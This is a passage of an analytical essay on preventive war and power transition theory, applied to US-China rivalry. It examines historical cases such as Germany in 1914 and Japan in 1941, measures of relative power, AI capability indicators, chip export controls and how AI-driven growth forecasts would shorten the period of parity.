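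Copeland makes the stronger argument about motives, but he is more confident that Germany wanted a general war from the start than his evidence justifies. The murder of the heir to the throne gave Austria a stronger reason to act than it had in 1913, which could explain some of the change in German policy. Moltke may only have been worried about his timetable. The "still" in Riezler's diary is one word in a secretary's account of a conversation, and historians have asked whether Riezler rewrote the July entries afterwards.

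Stephen Schuker, a historian who mostly sides with Copeland, points out that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Robert Jervis, who introduced the debate, thinks their fears were not unreasonable. Either way, they were guessing what a stronger Russia would do. A government that foresaw a rival's AI breakthrough would have even less evidence of how the rival would act afterward.

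Jervis doubts that historians will ever reach a lasting consensus. He adds that if scholars with open archives cannot agree after a century, it is not surprising that the leaders of 1914 misunderstood one another. The archives for recent wars are still closed. Barry Posen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has called Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine a preventive war, and Goldgeier, Taylor and Posen (2026) already debate that claim in *Correspondence*.

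### Rising powers whose growth slows

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argues instead in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) that the most dangerous states of the past 150 years have been "peaking powers", whose rise has slowed but not stopped. Rapid growth gave these states the means to expand, raised their citizens' expectations and alarmed their rivals. When growth slowed, their leaders feared they were losing their chance to expand. A booming state can safely back down in a crisis because it will be stronger next year, and a state in steep decline may lack the means to expand.

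Beckley's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, an earlier version of the study, gives the selection rule. A great power qualifies if its economy grew by at least 3.5% a year for a decade or more and its average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. Beckley counts "nearly a dozen" cases and reports that none of these powers quietly accepted slower growth. The table shows seven cases that he describes.

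| Power | Slowdown | Response |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Late 19th century | High tariffs, a large navy, war with Spain, annexations |
| Russia | Around 1900 | Military occupation of parts of Manchuria and Korea |
| Germany | Between the world wars | Conquest in Europe |
| Japan | Between the world wars | Conquest in Asia |
| France | 1970s | A dozen military interventions in Africa over two decades |
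| Japan | 1970s | Heavy foreign investment, naval patrols far from home |
| Russia | After 2009 | Pressure on its neighbours, annexation of Crimea |

"Expansion" here includes both buying foreign companies and invading Poland, so the finding that every state expanded is less impressive. Only interwar Germany and Japan started a war with another great power. Russia fought Japan in 1904–05, but Japan, the faster-rising state, struck first. The German case also fits awkwardly, because Germany went to war in 1939 after six years of rapid recovery from the Depression. The rule selects only states whose growth slowed, so it provides no comparison with states that kept growing. The United States, for example, might have built a navy in the 1890s even if its growth had not slowed.

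Beckley (2023) offers a more useful explanation of why the cases differ. *The Dangers of Peak China* argues that a slowing power is more likely to use force if foreign markets are closing and its government is autocratic. Japan in the 1970s could sell abroad and buy the oil it needed. Japan in the 1930s faced trade barriers and tried to seize what it lacked. Although both cases involve the same country, they differ in much besides trade, since by the 1970s Japan was also a democracy, an American ally and constitutionally barred from waging war.

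Beckley had earlier applied the idea to China with the historian Hal Brands. In *China Is a Declining Power*, Brands and Beckley (2021) offer Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as better guides than the Thucydides Trap. But as the Responsible Statecraft (2022) review of their later book describes them, Germany was losing ground demographically and Japan strategically. A state can lose ground in either way while its economy keeps growing at the usual rate, so these two cases are closer to Copeland's kind of decline than to a growth slowdown.

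The two theories imply different dangers from AI. Copeland would worry about a strong state that could not match a rival's new technology, even if the state's own economy was doing well. Beckley would worry more about a state whose growth had stalled. His argument implies that such a state would become more patient if AI revived its growth.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 shows how a much weaker state can come to prefer war. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that Japan's output was 21% of America's in 1938 and 18% in 1941. American output grew by about 16% in 1941 alone, an increase equal to roughly three-quarters of Japan's economy. The economist Robert Gordon writes that historians have never doubted that American resources overwhelmed Japan's.

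Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the American government froze Japan's assets, and this soon ended oil sales in practice. Britain and the Dutch East Indies imposed similar restrictions. Japan had enough oil in reserve for about two years, or less in a large war.

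The naval balance was also about to get worse for Japan. In 1940 Congress had voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70%. Japan had roughly 70% of American naval strength in late 1941, but its planners expected the ratio to fall to about 50% by 1943 and 30% by 1944.

The Japanese government could accept American terms, which included withdrawing from China. It could wait while its oil ran down and the American fleet grew. Or it could seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, which its planners assumed would mean fighting the United States as well. Prime Minister Tojo Hideki told a conference in the emperor's presence on 5 November that Japan would have no oil for military use within two years. He feared that it would become a third-class nation if it did nothing.

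Few of those present expected to defeat the United States outright. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned that he could promise success for only six months or a year. Japan's leaders hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to negotiate a peace. According to the records, they thought their chances were poor, expected them to become much worse, and regarded the peace on offer as another form of defeat.

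Power transition theory does not predict Japan's war with the United States. Japan was dissatisfied, but its output was far below 80% of America's. A defender could reply that the Pacific was a regional hierarchy, where Japan's fleet was much closer to parity than its economy. That reply has some merit, but it requires choosing the measure after the outcome is known. Copeland's theory also fits poorly, because in a world of several great powers he expects a major war to come from a state with marked military superiority, which Japan lacked. The bargaining models fit better because in them a state's motive for preventive war depends mainly on how far its chances of winning are about to fall.

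Japan was an extreme case, but great powers have often challenged a much richer leader. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Jennifer Lind (2024) finds that great powers since 1820 often had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP. The Soviet Union kept up the Cold War with a GDP that peaked at about 44% of America's. Lind concludes that debates about when China will overtake the United States use the wrong benchmark, because a state can mount a serious challenge long before parity.

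Other governments also controlled part of Japan's decline. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in standard models a rising state avoids war so that it can keep growing, which makes Germany and Japan in the Second World War a puzzle. They object that earlier models do not let a state's growth depend on its access to the international economy. If growth does depend on that access, a rival can turn a rising state into a declining one by cutting off something it needs. Even a renewed American promise to sell oil would have left Japan exposed to another embargo. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, though losing them would set a country back more gradually than losing the oil its navy needs to leave port.

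### Declining states that cut back

Preventive war is one response to decline. Another is retrenchment, in which a state reduces its commitments, spends less on its armed forces and relies more on allies. MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline?*, looked for every case since 1870 in which a great power fell at least one place in the ranking by share of world output and stayed there for five years or more. They found 18. A summary of their results, the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, gives these counts:

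- Between 11 and 15 of the 18 declining states retrenched (61–83%), depending on how strictly one defines the term.
- War broke out close to the change in rank in between one and four cases (6–22%).
- Six of the 15 retrenching states later regained their former rank, and none of the other three did.

Declining states were also 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute. Over five years their military spending rose by 2.2%, compared with 8.4% for other great powers. Democracies and autocracies retrenched about equally often.

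MacDonald and Parent selected cases of decline rather than cases of war, so their sample includes the peaceful declines that Copeland's method leaves out. Their war rate is well below the roughly one in two that Organski and Kugler found among contenders. Part of the difference must come from how the studies define their cases, since a great power that slips from fourth place to fifth has less at stake than one that loses first place.

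Their sample has the opposite weakness to Copeland's. It includes a state only after it has been overtaken, so, like the tests that use observed power, it can miss wars that leaders start because they foresee a decline. The evidence that retrenchment helps a state recover is also slight. None of the three states that did not retrench regained their rank, but there would be about a 22% chance of that result even if they had the same 40% chance of recovering as the states that did retrench.

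The finding most relevant to AI is that the fastest-declining states cut back the most. This seems to conflict with the formal models, but both can be true, because a state in rapid decline has more reason to fight and less money to do it with. However, the declines since 1870 took place at ordinary rates of growth. A great power that fell behind within a few years because of AI might still have the army it built when it was stronger, and would have had little time to find new allies.

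### Rising states that help declining ones

A declining state has less reason to fight if it expects the rising one to treat it well, and sometimes that expectation is reasonable. *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations* (Shifrinson 2018) argues that a rising state supports a declining one when it needs help against other great powers and the declining state can provide it. If the declining state has nothing to offer, the rising state exploits its weakness. How far the rising state goes depends on whether the declining state can still hurt it.

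He tested this on the declines of Britain after 1945 and the Soviet Union in the 1980s. The United States bargained hard over loans to Britain while Britain was still militarily strong, then gave it extensive help once British power collapsed in 1947. The Soviet Union also courted Britain and even offered an alliance. When the Soviet Union declined, the United States moved cautiously as long as the Soviet army held eastern Europe, but pushed for a reunified Germany inside NATO after the revolutions of 1989.

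These cases weaken the assumption that a state that falls behind will be at its rival's mercy, but support for a declining state is not always good for peace. Shifrinson's example of strong support is Germany's backing of Austria-Hungary before 1914, which helped turn a Balkan quarrel into a world war. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly also objects that he treats states as single rational actors and leaves out domestic politics.

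His argument requires a third great power for the rising state to fear. In 2018 he suggested that China might see some value in a declining United States because Japan, Russia and India were close by. Lind, however, classes none of them as a great power. If she is right, the main restraint on a China that overtook the United States would be American military strength. Likewise, if AI put the United States far ahead, the main restraint on it would be Chinese military strength.

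### Wars that governments considered and rejected

Some governments seriously considered preventive war and decided against it. In 1887 German generals urged an attack on Russia before it grew stronger. Otto von Bismarck, who once compared preventive war to suicide from fear of death, refused, and the two countries stayed at peace for another 27 years. Germany did not attack Russia in 1905 either, although it had a better opportunity than it would have in 1914, because Japan had just beaten the Russian army and Russia was in revolution.

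The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons until 1949, and some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it lasted. A 1950 policy review known as NSC-68 rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant and partly because bombing alone was unlikely to make the Soviet Union surrender. In 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Soviet leaders about joint action against China's nuclear programme, but they showed no interest. The following year, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would have little effect on the balance of power.

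These decisions fit parts of Copeland's theory, since a shift that looks shallow gives a state little reason to fight. The Soviet Union in the 1980s is harder for the theory to explain. It faced a deep decline, still had an enormous army and had only one equal. Copeland thinks even the weaker of two great powers may attack under these conditions. Instead, the Soviet Union gave up eastern Europe almost without using force. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, though Soviet leaders also believed for several years that reform would restore their economy.

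A government that decides against war may only be postponing it. Until July 1914, a historian could have counted Germany in 1912–13 as a government that considered war and chose peace. Historians have found many more leaders who talked about preventive war than leaders who started one. Refusals leave fewer records than wars, since a minister who dismisses a general's proposal may never write down why, so even this count probably understates how often governments decided to live with a rival's rise.

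## Measuring the balance between the United States and China

Whether China has already overtaken the United States or has yet to do so depends on how one measures power. Parity is the range between 80% and 120% of American power. In the latest figures, China is still below that range on two of the four common measures, and it rose above the range years ago on the other two.

| Measure | China as a share of the United States | Entered the parity range | Left it |
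|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates | 66% (2026) | Never (peak of 77% in 2021) | – |
| GDP at purchasing power parity | 136% (2026) | 2011 | 2020 |
| CINC | Over 150% (2016) | By the 1980s | Early 2000s |
| GDP × GDP per person | About 45% (2026) | Never | – |

The GDP ratios use the data behind the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October. The 2026 figures are estimates and assume that inflation-adjusted exchange rates stay at about their August level. The CINC figures are approximate and end in 2016, the last year in version 6 of the index.

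### What each measure counts

GDP at market exchange rates converts Chinese output into dollars at the market price of the yuan, so it moves with the currency. It is a good guide to what a country can buy abroad, including foreign chips. Between 2021 and 2025, China's GDP in dollars rose by only 8% while America's rose by 30%, so China fell from 77% of the American level to 64%. Chinese output kept growing during this period, but the yuan weakened and prices rose much less in China than in the United States. If the yuan now rose by a little over 20%, China would enter the parity range without producing anything more.

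Purchasing power parity avoids this problem by valuing both countries' output at a common set of prices. DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* explains that a haircut counts the same in Chengdu as in Chicago. The adjustment for differences in quality is imperfect, however. The article cites World Bank figures for 2025 of $41.2 trillion for China and $30.8 trillion for the United States, which give almost the same ratio as the IMF's. On this measure, China overtook the United States in 2016 and spent about nine years in the parity range, which implies that its economy grew about 4.5 percentage points a year faster.

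This measure suits things a government buys at home, such as soldiers' pay and locally built ships. Lind notes that this adjustment would add well over $100 billion to the figure for China's military spending. But the measure overstates what China can import and, like any measure of total output, can make a poor and populous country look stronger than it is.

CINC has that fault to a much greater degree. It gives weight to steel, energy use and population, and leaves out technology, skill and the quality of government. It put China nearly level with the United States in the 1980s, when Chinese output at purchasing power parity was between a tenth and a sixth of America's. Lind lists other results that few experts would accept. In the CINC data, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the 1970s, just as the Soviets were falling behind in technology, and India ranked far above Britain,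 France and Germany in 2007.

Michael Beckley's alternative is to multiply GDP by GDP per person. He reasons that a large population produces a lot but also costs a lot to feed, govern and police, and that only what remains can support power abroad. The product equals GDP squared divided by population, so China's score relative to America's is

(ratio of GDPs)² ÷ (ratio of populations)

China's GDP at purchasing power parity is about 1.36 times that of the United States in 2026, and its population is about 4.1 times as large. Measured by GDP multiplied by GDP per person, China is therefore at about 45% of the American level (1.36² ÷ 4.1). Lind, using older price data, calculated 36% for 2023. With GDP at market rates, the figure is only about 11%. To reach 80%, China would need an economy about 1.8 times the size of America's at purchasing power parity.

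The formula has some odd consequences. If 100 million Chinese people who produced nothing emigrated, China's score would rise by about 8%. The formula also counts output twice, so a 10% rise in output with no change in population raises the score by 21%. If AI increased a country's output without increasing its population, Beckley's measure would therefore rise about twice as fast as GDP.

Lind's main objection is that an average doesn't show the best that a country can do. The Soviet Union never had more than 37% of America's GDP per person, yet it built advanced nuclear weapons and spacecraft by depriving its citizens of consumer goods. China's average combines poor inland provinces with cities such as Beijing and Shanghai, where close to 50 million people have much higher incomes. The national average is an especially poor guide to a country's ability to develop a technology such as AI,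 because only a small part of the workforce develops it. The average may be a better guide to how much of the economy can use the technology.

### Predicting who wins

A measure of power should help predict which state wins a dispute. Researchers usually compare two states by the capability ratio, which is one state's share of their combined CINC score. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) tested this ratio on the outcomes of militarised disputes and found that it predicted them barely better than random guessing.

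Applying machine learning to the data behind CINC produced the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which predicted dispute outcomes about ten times better than CINC did. This suggests that the data have some value and that much of CINC's weakness comes from how it combines them. The new score is also closer to what the bargaining models require, because it estimates a state's chance of winning, whereas CINC estimates its share of world resources such as steel production and military personnel.

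Changing the measure of power can reverse a finding about when states fight. When Carroll and Kenkel reran an earlier study of power and conflict with their score, the risk of conflict was always highest when the state that received the least from the existing arrangement had a preponderance of power. This fits poorly with the idea that danger peaks near parity and then passes. If the same held for great powers, a China well past 120% of American power could be more dangerous than a China at 100%, provided it still received less than its strength could command. Carroll and Kenkel also replaced the capability ratio with their score in 18 other studies and usually improved the fit, so the ratio's weakness is not confined to one result.

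Most militarised disputes are small, however, and a score that predicts how they end may be a poor guide to the outcome of a war between the United States and China, which would depend on where the two countries fought. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article from the Marine Corps University, argues that power transition theory is poor at predicting particular conflicts because GDP and CINC omit power projection, doctrine, readiness and geography.

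*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) likewise criticises research on relative power for leaving out the "loss-of-strength gradient", the decline in a state's usable power with distance from home. Taiwan is about 160 kilometres from the Chinese coast and across the Pacific from California. Lind judges that the United States would struggle to project effective force into East Asia during a war. China could therefore have reached or passed local parity while remaining far weaker worldwide.

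### Lind's case for a bipolar world

Lind avoids choosing a definition of power by starting with the states that historians and political scientists agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990, and asking which measures identify them. GDP, Beckley's product, military spending and military personnel all do, but GDP per person alone does not. She then compares China in 2023 with past great powers, giving each figure as a percentage of the leading state's level.

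| Measure | Middle half of past great powers | Median | China in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at purchasing power parity | 17–45 | 27 | 130 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 8–28 | 15 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 32 |
| Military personnel | 88–267 | 175 | 153 |

China's score on Beckley's measure is more than twice that of the median great power, though Beckley reads it as a sign of how far China trails the United States. Lind concludes that China is a superpower, meaning one of the strongest states and far ahead of the next in line. Japan and Germany have economies large enough for a great power but small armed forces, and India and Russia spend far too little on their armed forces. That leaves the United States and China as the only great powers, which makes the system bipolar.

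She supports this by comparing China to the Soviet Union, which it exceeds on almost every measure except military spending as a share of GDP. The Soviet Union spent 12–14% of its GDP on defence, while China spends an estimated 1.7–2%, so China could arm much more heavily.

Her method checks measures against scholars' opinions of who counted as a great power, not against who won or started wars. The thresholds are also loose, because she treats the middle half of past cases as the normal range, and a quarter of the cases that scholars counted as great powers fell below it. This makes it harder to rule out Russia or India. China's place is more secure because it is within or above the normal range on every measure in the table.

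The Cold War showed that bipolarity does not require parity. If Lind is right, an American lead in AI that kept China below 80% of the American level would prevent the overtaking that Organski's followers regard as the main danger, but it would not end the rivalry.

### Near parity without a war

At purchasing power parity, China entered the range in 2011, overtook the United States in 2016 and left the range in 2020, and the two countries did not fight. This is evidence against power transition theory, but a single peaceful case is weak evidence. If a sceptic put the risk of war at 10%, compared with roughly 50% in Organski and Kugler's test, then peace was 90% likely in the sceptic's view and 50% likely under the theory. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic by about 1.8 to 1.

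Defenders of the theory could reply that purchasing power parity is the wrong measure and that the transition has not begun. But a new measure must also work for the old cases, or it is only a way to save the theory. Beckley's measure does fairly well on this test. Angus Maddison's historical estimates, which Lind also uses, put Germany's output in 1913 about 6% above Britain's but its output per person about 26% below. On Beckley's measure, Germany therefore had about 78% of Britain's power, just outside the parity range, whereas China today has about 45% of America's.

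By Beckley's measure, however, Germany had not overtaken Britain when the First World War began. Defenders of power transition theory who use this measure to explain the peace between the United States and China therefore lose part of Organski and Kugler's evidence that major wars break out after one power overtakes another.

Another possible reply is that China was not dissatisfied enough. It had grown rich through trade under the existing order, and by a count that Lind cites, it doubled its memberships of international institutions between 1990 and 2010. But during the years of parity it was also building up its forces and pressing territorial claims against its neighbours. The reply therefore risks using the peace itself as evidence that China was satisfied. It also implies, oddly, that if China has become dissatisfied only recently, the two conditions for war never coincided, because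 China's economy, measured at purchasing power parity, had already left the parity range.

Nuclear deterrence is a simpler explanation of the peace. If it prevented a war between 2011 and 2020, it could also prevent one during a later transition, whatever caused that transition.

A defender might also say that it is too early to tell. China's military power may be lagging behind its economy, as Germany's navy did before 1914. In 2023 China spent about a third as much on its armed forces as the United States did. Organski and Kugler's test used twenty-year periods, and one that began in 2011 would end in about 2031, so by their procedure the test is unfinished. This reply is reasonable as long as it sets a deadline. Without one, a defender could attribute any length of peace to the lag.

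The objection to the measure and the argument that there is a lag are the most useful of these replies, because later events could prove them wrong. If the measure is flawed and the transition has not begun, the danger depends on whether AI brings it about. The dangerous years may already be here if the economic transition is over and the military balance has yet to fully shift.

### Who leads in AI

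None of the four measures directly counts what a country needs to develop and use AI. The figures below come closer, but some are more than a year old, and data-centre construction has moved quickly since then.

| Measure | United States | China | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of known AI supercomputing capacity, May 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | United States |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion | United States |
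| Average lag behind the best model, 2023–25 | – | About 7 months | United States |
| Share of the world's data-centre electricity use, 2024 | 45% | 25% | United States |
| Total electricity generation, 2024 | 4,400 TWh | 10,100 TWh | China |
| New industrial robots, 2024 | 34,000 | 295,000 | China |

The estimates of computing capacity and of the model lag come from the research group Epoch AI. Its count of supercomputers covers only a fraction of the world's total and could easily miss secret Chinese ones, but a five-to-one lead leaves much room for error. The investment figures, from Stanford University's AI Index, leave out most Chinese state funding and so exaggerate the American lead.

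The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with perhaps a fifth of the computing capacity, which suggests that ideas spread quickly or that Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently. The comparison covers only released models. It also measures each country's best model, not how many copies each country could run, which may matter more for economic growth.

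According to the International Energy Agency, China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but American data centres use more than Chinese ones. China's advantage in electricity therefore matters mainly for future expansion. If power supply limited American data centres while China could still add capacity quickly, the ratio of computing power could shift in China's favour, provided China had the chips.

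The robot figures, from the International Federation of Robotics, show adoption in industry. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Its manufacturing workforce is also much larger, so the difference per worker is smaller, with 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in China and 295 in the United States in 2023. Many of these machines repeat fixed movements and use little AI, but a country with so many automated factories has more places to install better software.

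Research gives China another advantage. Lind cites a 2023 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that found China ahead in high-impact research across most of the critical technologies it tracked. She also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding among those who doubt that this lead will let China overtake the United States in innovation. Ding stresses how widely an economy adopts a new technology, since discoveries do little for national power if most firms never use them.

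The United States therefore leads in the resources needed to build the most capable models, and China leads in several of those needed to use AI in manufacturing. Which lead matters more for relative power depends on where the gains from AI arise. If they come mainly from automated research and office work, computing power will limit growth more than industrial capacity will, and the United States is better placed. If they come mainly from making physical goods, China's factories and power stations matter more.

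### Chip controls

The American government has tried to preserve the country's lead in computing power. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. In 2025 it let the chipmaker Nvidia resume selling some less advanced chips to China. In 2024 Lind thought that China was adapting successfully and had made significant progress in semiconductors.

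The early rules focused on where chips were shipped, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in a foreign data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this remote access. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect on the balance.

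With chip controls, the United States is trying to slow the domestic growth that, in Organski's account, lets a latecomer catch up. If AI adds little to growth, withholding chips will hardly change the ratio of the two economies. If it adds a great deal, the controls could be among the most effective peaceful means the United States has of slowing China's growth, but the Chinese government would then have more reason to see them as an attempt to hold the country down.

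Controls therefore act on both of the theory's conditions for war. They may reduce China's power, or at least slow its growth, while giving it more reason to reject an order in which the United States can cut off a vital technology. They also encourage China to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, the United States will have delayed it for some years but lost its leverage.

Even if AI let the American economy grow three percentage points a year faster than China's, the implications for power transition theory would be unclear, because they depend on how output is measured. At market exchange rates, China would fall further below the parity range. At purchasing power parity, China's output would drop from 136% of American output to 120% in a little over four years, and the two countries would re-enter the range with the United States growing faster.

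## Growth models and the length of the parity window

AI would change the length of the parity window by changing the growth gap, which depends on how much AI adds to output and how evenly the two states share the gain. Economists' estimates of how much AI will add differ by a factor of several hundred. Most forecasts cover one country or the whole world, so they don't show how two rivals would share the gain.

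### How AI adds to power

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* argues that AI changes the sources of power in the theory's formula, which are population, productivity and political capacity. It criticises other scholars for treating AI as a separate capability. A team at OpenAI reached a similar view after interviewing former American defence secretaries and national security advisers. According to Laird's *AI and International Security* (2026), the team expects AI to matter more through the structures that underpin national power than through autonomous weapons or cyber operations.

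The formula still works whether one counts an AI system that does a person's job as an extra worker or as higher output per person, because total output is the same.

AI-driven growth could raise or lower a state's political capacity. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models the American economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, output is 32% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, but total wages are only 0.5% higher. Almost all the gain goes to the owners of capital, and unemployment reaches 12%. A government that relied on taxing wages would therefore collect little more from a much larger economy and would have many more people to support. If two states grew equally fast, the one that adapted its taxes sooner would gain more usable power.

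### The case for explosive growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as an increase in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. The growth rate has risen tenfold twice before, from 0.03% to 0.3% a year over thousands of years, and then to 3% over a few hundred years.

Davidson attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer families began to have fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. If AI systems could replace workers, the loop could start again, because an economy can spend its output on building more AI systems. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from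 certain. He also reports that in the most thorough survey he could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100.

Growth could become explosive even if technology stopped improving. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show this with a textbook model in which AI systems do the same work as people. Output grows by more than 30% a year if

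cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate that enough hardware to match the human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, a savings rate of 20% is sufficient, which is within the normal range for Western countries. The estimate assumes software that uses its hardware as efficiently as the brain does and can take over work throughout the economy. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Regulation could prevent it, as could shortages of land and energy.

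How much AI speeds up growth depends largely on what it automates. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines. Automating research alone might not have this effect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for when it would. New ideas get harder to find, which slows growth, but advances in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if those two effects together are stronger than the slowdown. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output heads towards infinity.

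### Why most economists expect less

The lowest well-known estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares it with an estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula. The formula multiplies four numbers to get the total productivity gain over ten years.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
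| Share of the economy made up of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on each | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences multiply, so one result is ten times the other. The formula also has no term for AI's contribution to research, which drives much of the growth in Davidson's account.

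Korinek and Jones's scenarios use similar inputs over a shorter period. In the three scenarios, AI can affect 20%, 30% or 50% of the tasks in the economy by 2030, and people use it in 20%, 40% or 60% of the cases where they could. On the work it affects, AI raises productivity by 35%, 57% or 123%. American growth in 2030 is then 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year, compared with 2% without AI. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. They leave out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so their model cannot produce a singularity. Korinek also worked on the simulation that reaches a singularity in six years, so the contrast comes more from what each model includes than from differences in optimism between researchers.

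Growth may also be slower because the parts of an economy depend on one another. If making a car takes ten tasks and machines can do nine of them without limit, output is still limited by the workers doing the tenth, which economists call a weak link. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the private sector would have missed 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Yet when they project automation forward along historical lines, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead changed as fast as the computer industry has, growth would explode, but not until about 2060. These results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to measure which tasks firms automated each year, a step they call "heroic".

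Most economists still forecast growth close to the historical trend. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 69 economists and several other groups that ended in February 2026, found that the median economist expected American growth of about 2.5% a year. The working paper of the same name gives the usual forecasts as 2% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The economists put a 14% chance on a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots can do nearly all industrial work. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was 3.5% a year, with an 80% range for 2050 of 1% to 7%. They expected firms to take years to adopt the technology and shortages of energy and chips to hold it back.

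AI has advanced since that survey closed, but faster AI progress does not settle the question. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that AI capabilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They argue that double-digit growth would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people to keep spending on automated goods instead of turning to things that still need human workers or scarce materials. It would also require buyers for the extra output, investment by firms to produce it, little damage from AI-driven cyberattacks, and automated research that makes technology advance explosively. They expect at least some of these conditions to fail.

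They also suggest imagining how much richer a country would be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles output in that time, while 16.6% multiplies it by ten. This is a useful check on intuition but not an argument against explosive growth, since someone who expects self-replicating factories might accept the tenfold increase.

The forecasts differ mainly on how soon machines will do nearly every task that output depends on. Even with better software, the timing is uncertain, because construction, physical work or regulation could each still limit output.

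### From growth gap to parity window

If the challenger's output grows g faster than the dominant state's, the ratio between the two grows at the rate g. To cross the parity window it must rise from 0.8 to 1.2, which is a factor of 1.5. The window therefore lasts

T = ln(1.5) ÷ g ≈ 0.405 ÷ g

The parity window lasts about 13.5 years with a growth gap of 3 percentage points, 4.1 years with a gap of 10 points and 1.4 years with a gap of 30 points. These figures assume continuous compounding. With annual compounding, a state growing at 33% would take about 1.6 years to cross the window against a rival growing at 3%.

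The table applies the formula to the forecasts above, on the assumption that the two states would grow equally fast without AI and that only the challenger gains from it. Each window is therefore the shortest consistent with its forecast.

| Forecast | Extra growth from AI (points a year) | Parity window (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 580 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.4 | 101 |
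| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 60 |
| Rapid scenario in the economists' survey | 1 | 41 |
| Moll and Imas | 2–3 | 14–20 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 3.4 | 12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 13.4 | 3 |
| Explosive growth of 30% | 28 | 1.4 |

The figures for Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel cover only productivity, and the extra investment that usually follows would shorten their parity windows somewhat. For the economists' survey, the extra growth is growth in the rapid scenario minus the 2.5% the economists expected overall.

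Measured at purchasing power parity, China crossed the window in about nine years without AI-driven growth. Only the last two rows of the table show a shorter crossing. If most economists are right, AI would change who overtakes whom, and when, but each overtaking would take about as long as past ones, or longer.

### How short a window must be to cause war

The condition for war derived from the bargaining models can help assess whether a shorter parity window is more dangerous. The condition compares what the rising state will insist on later with what it can safely keep now.

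To apply the condition, suppose that a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two states' combined output. When the challenger has 80% of the dominant state's output, the dominant state's chance is 1 ÷ 1.8, or 56%. When the challenger reaches 120%, that chance falls to 1 ÷ 2.2, or 45%. The gap between the two states' growth rates affects how long this fall takes, but not its size.

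If war costs each side 2% of the stakes and the discount rate is 5%, war follows if

e^(−0.05T) × (1 − 0.45 − 0.02) > 1 − 0.56 + 0.02

Without rounding the two chances, this holds if T is less than about 2.5 years, which requires a growth gap of more than 16 percentage points. Even if war cost nothing, the gap would have to exceed 10 points. If the two sides' combined costs exceed about 10% of the stakes, crossing the window is never enough, however fast it happens, because the dominant state's chance of winning falls by only 10 percentage points.

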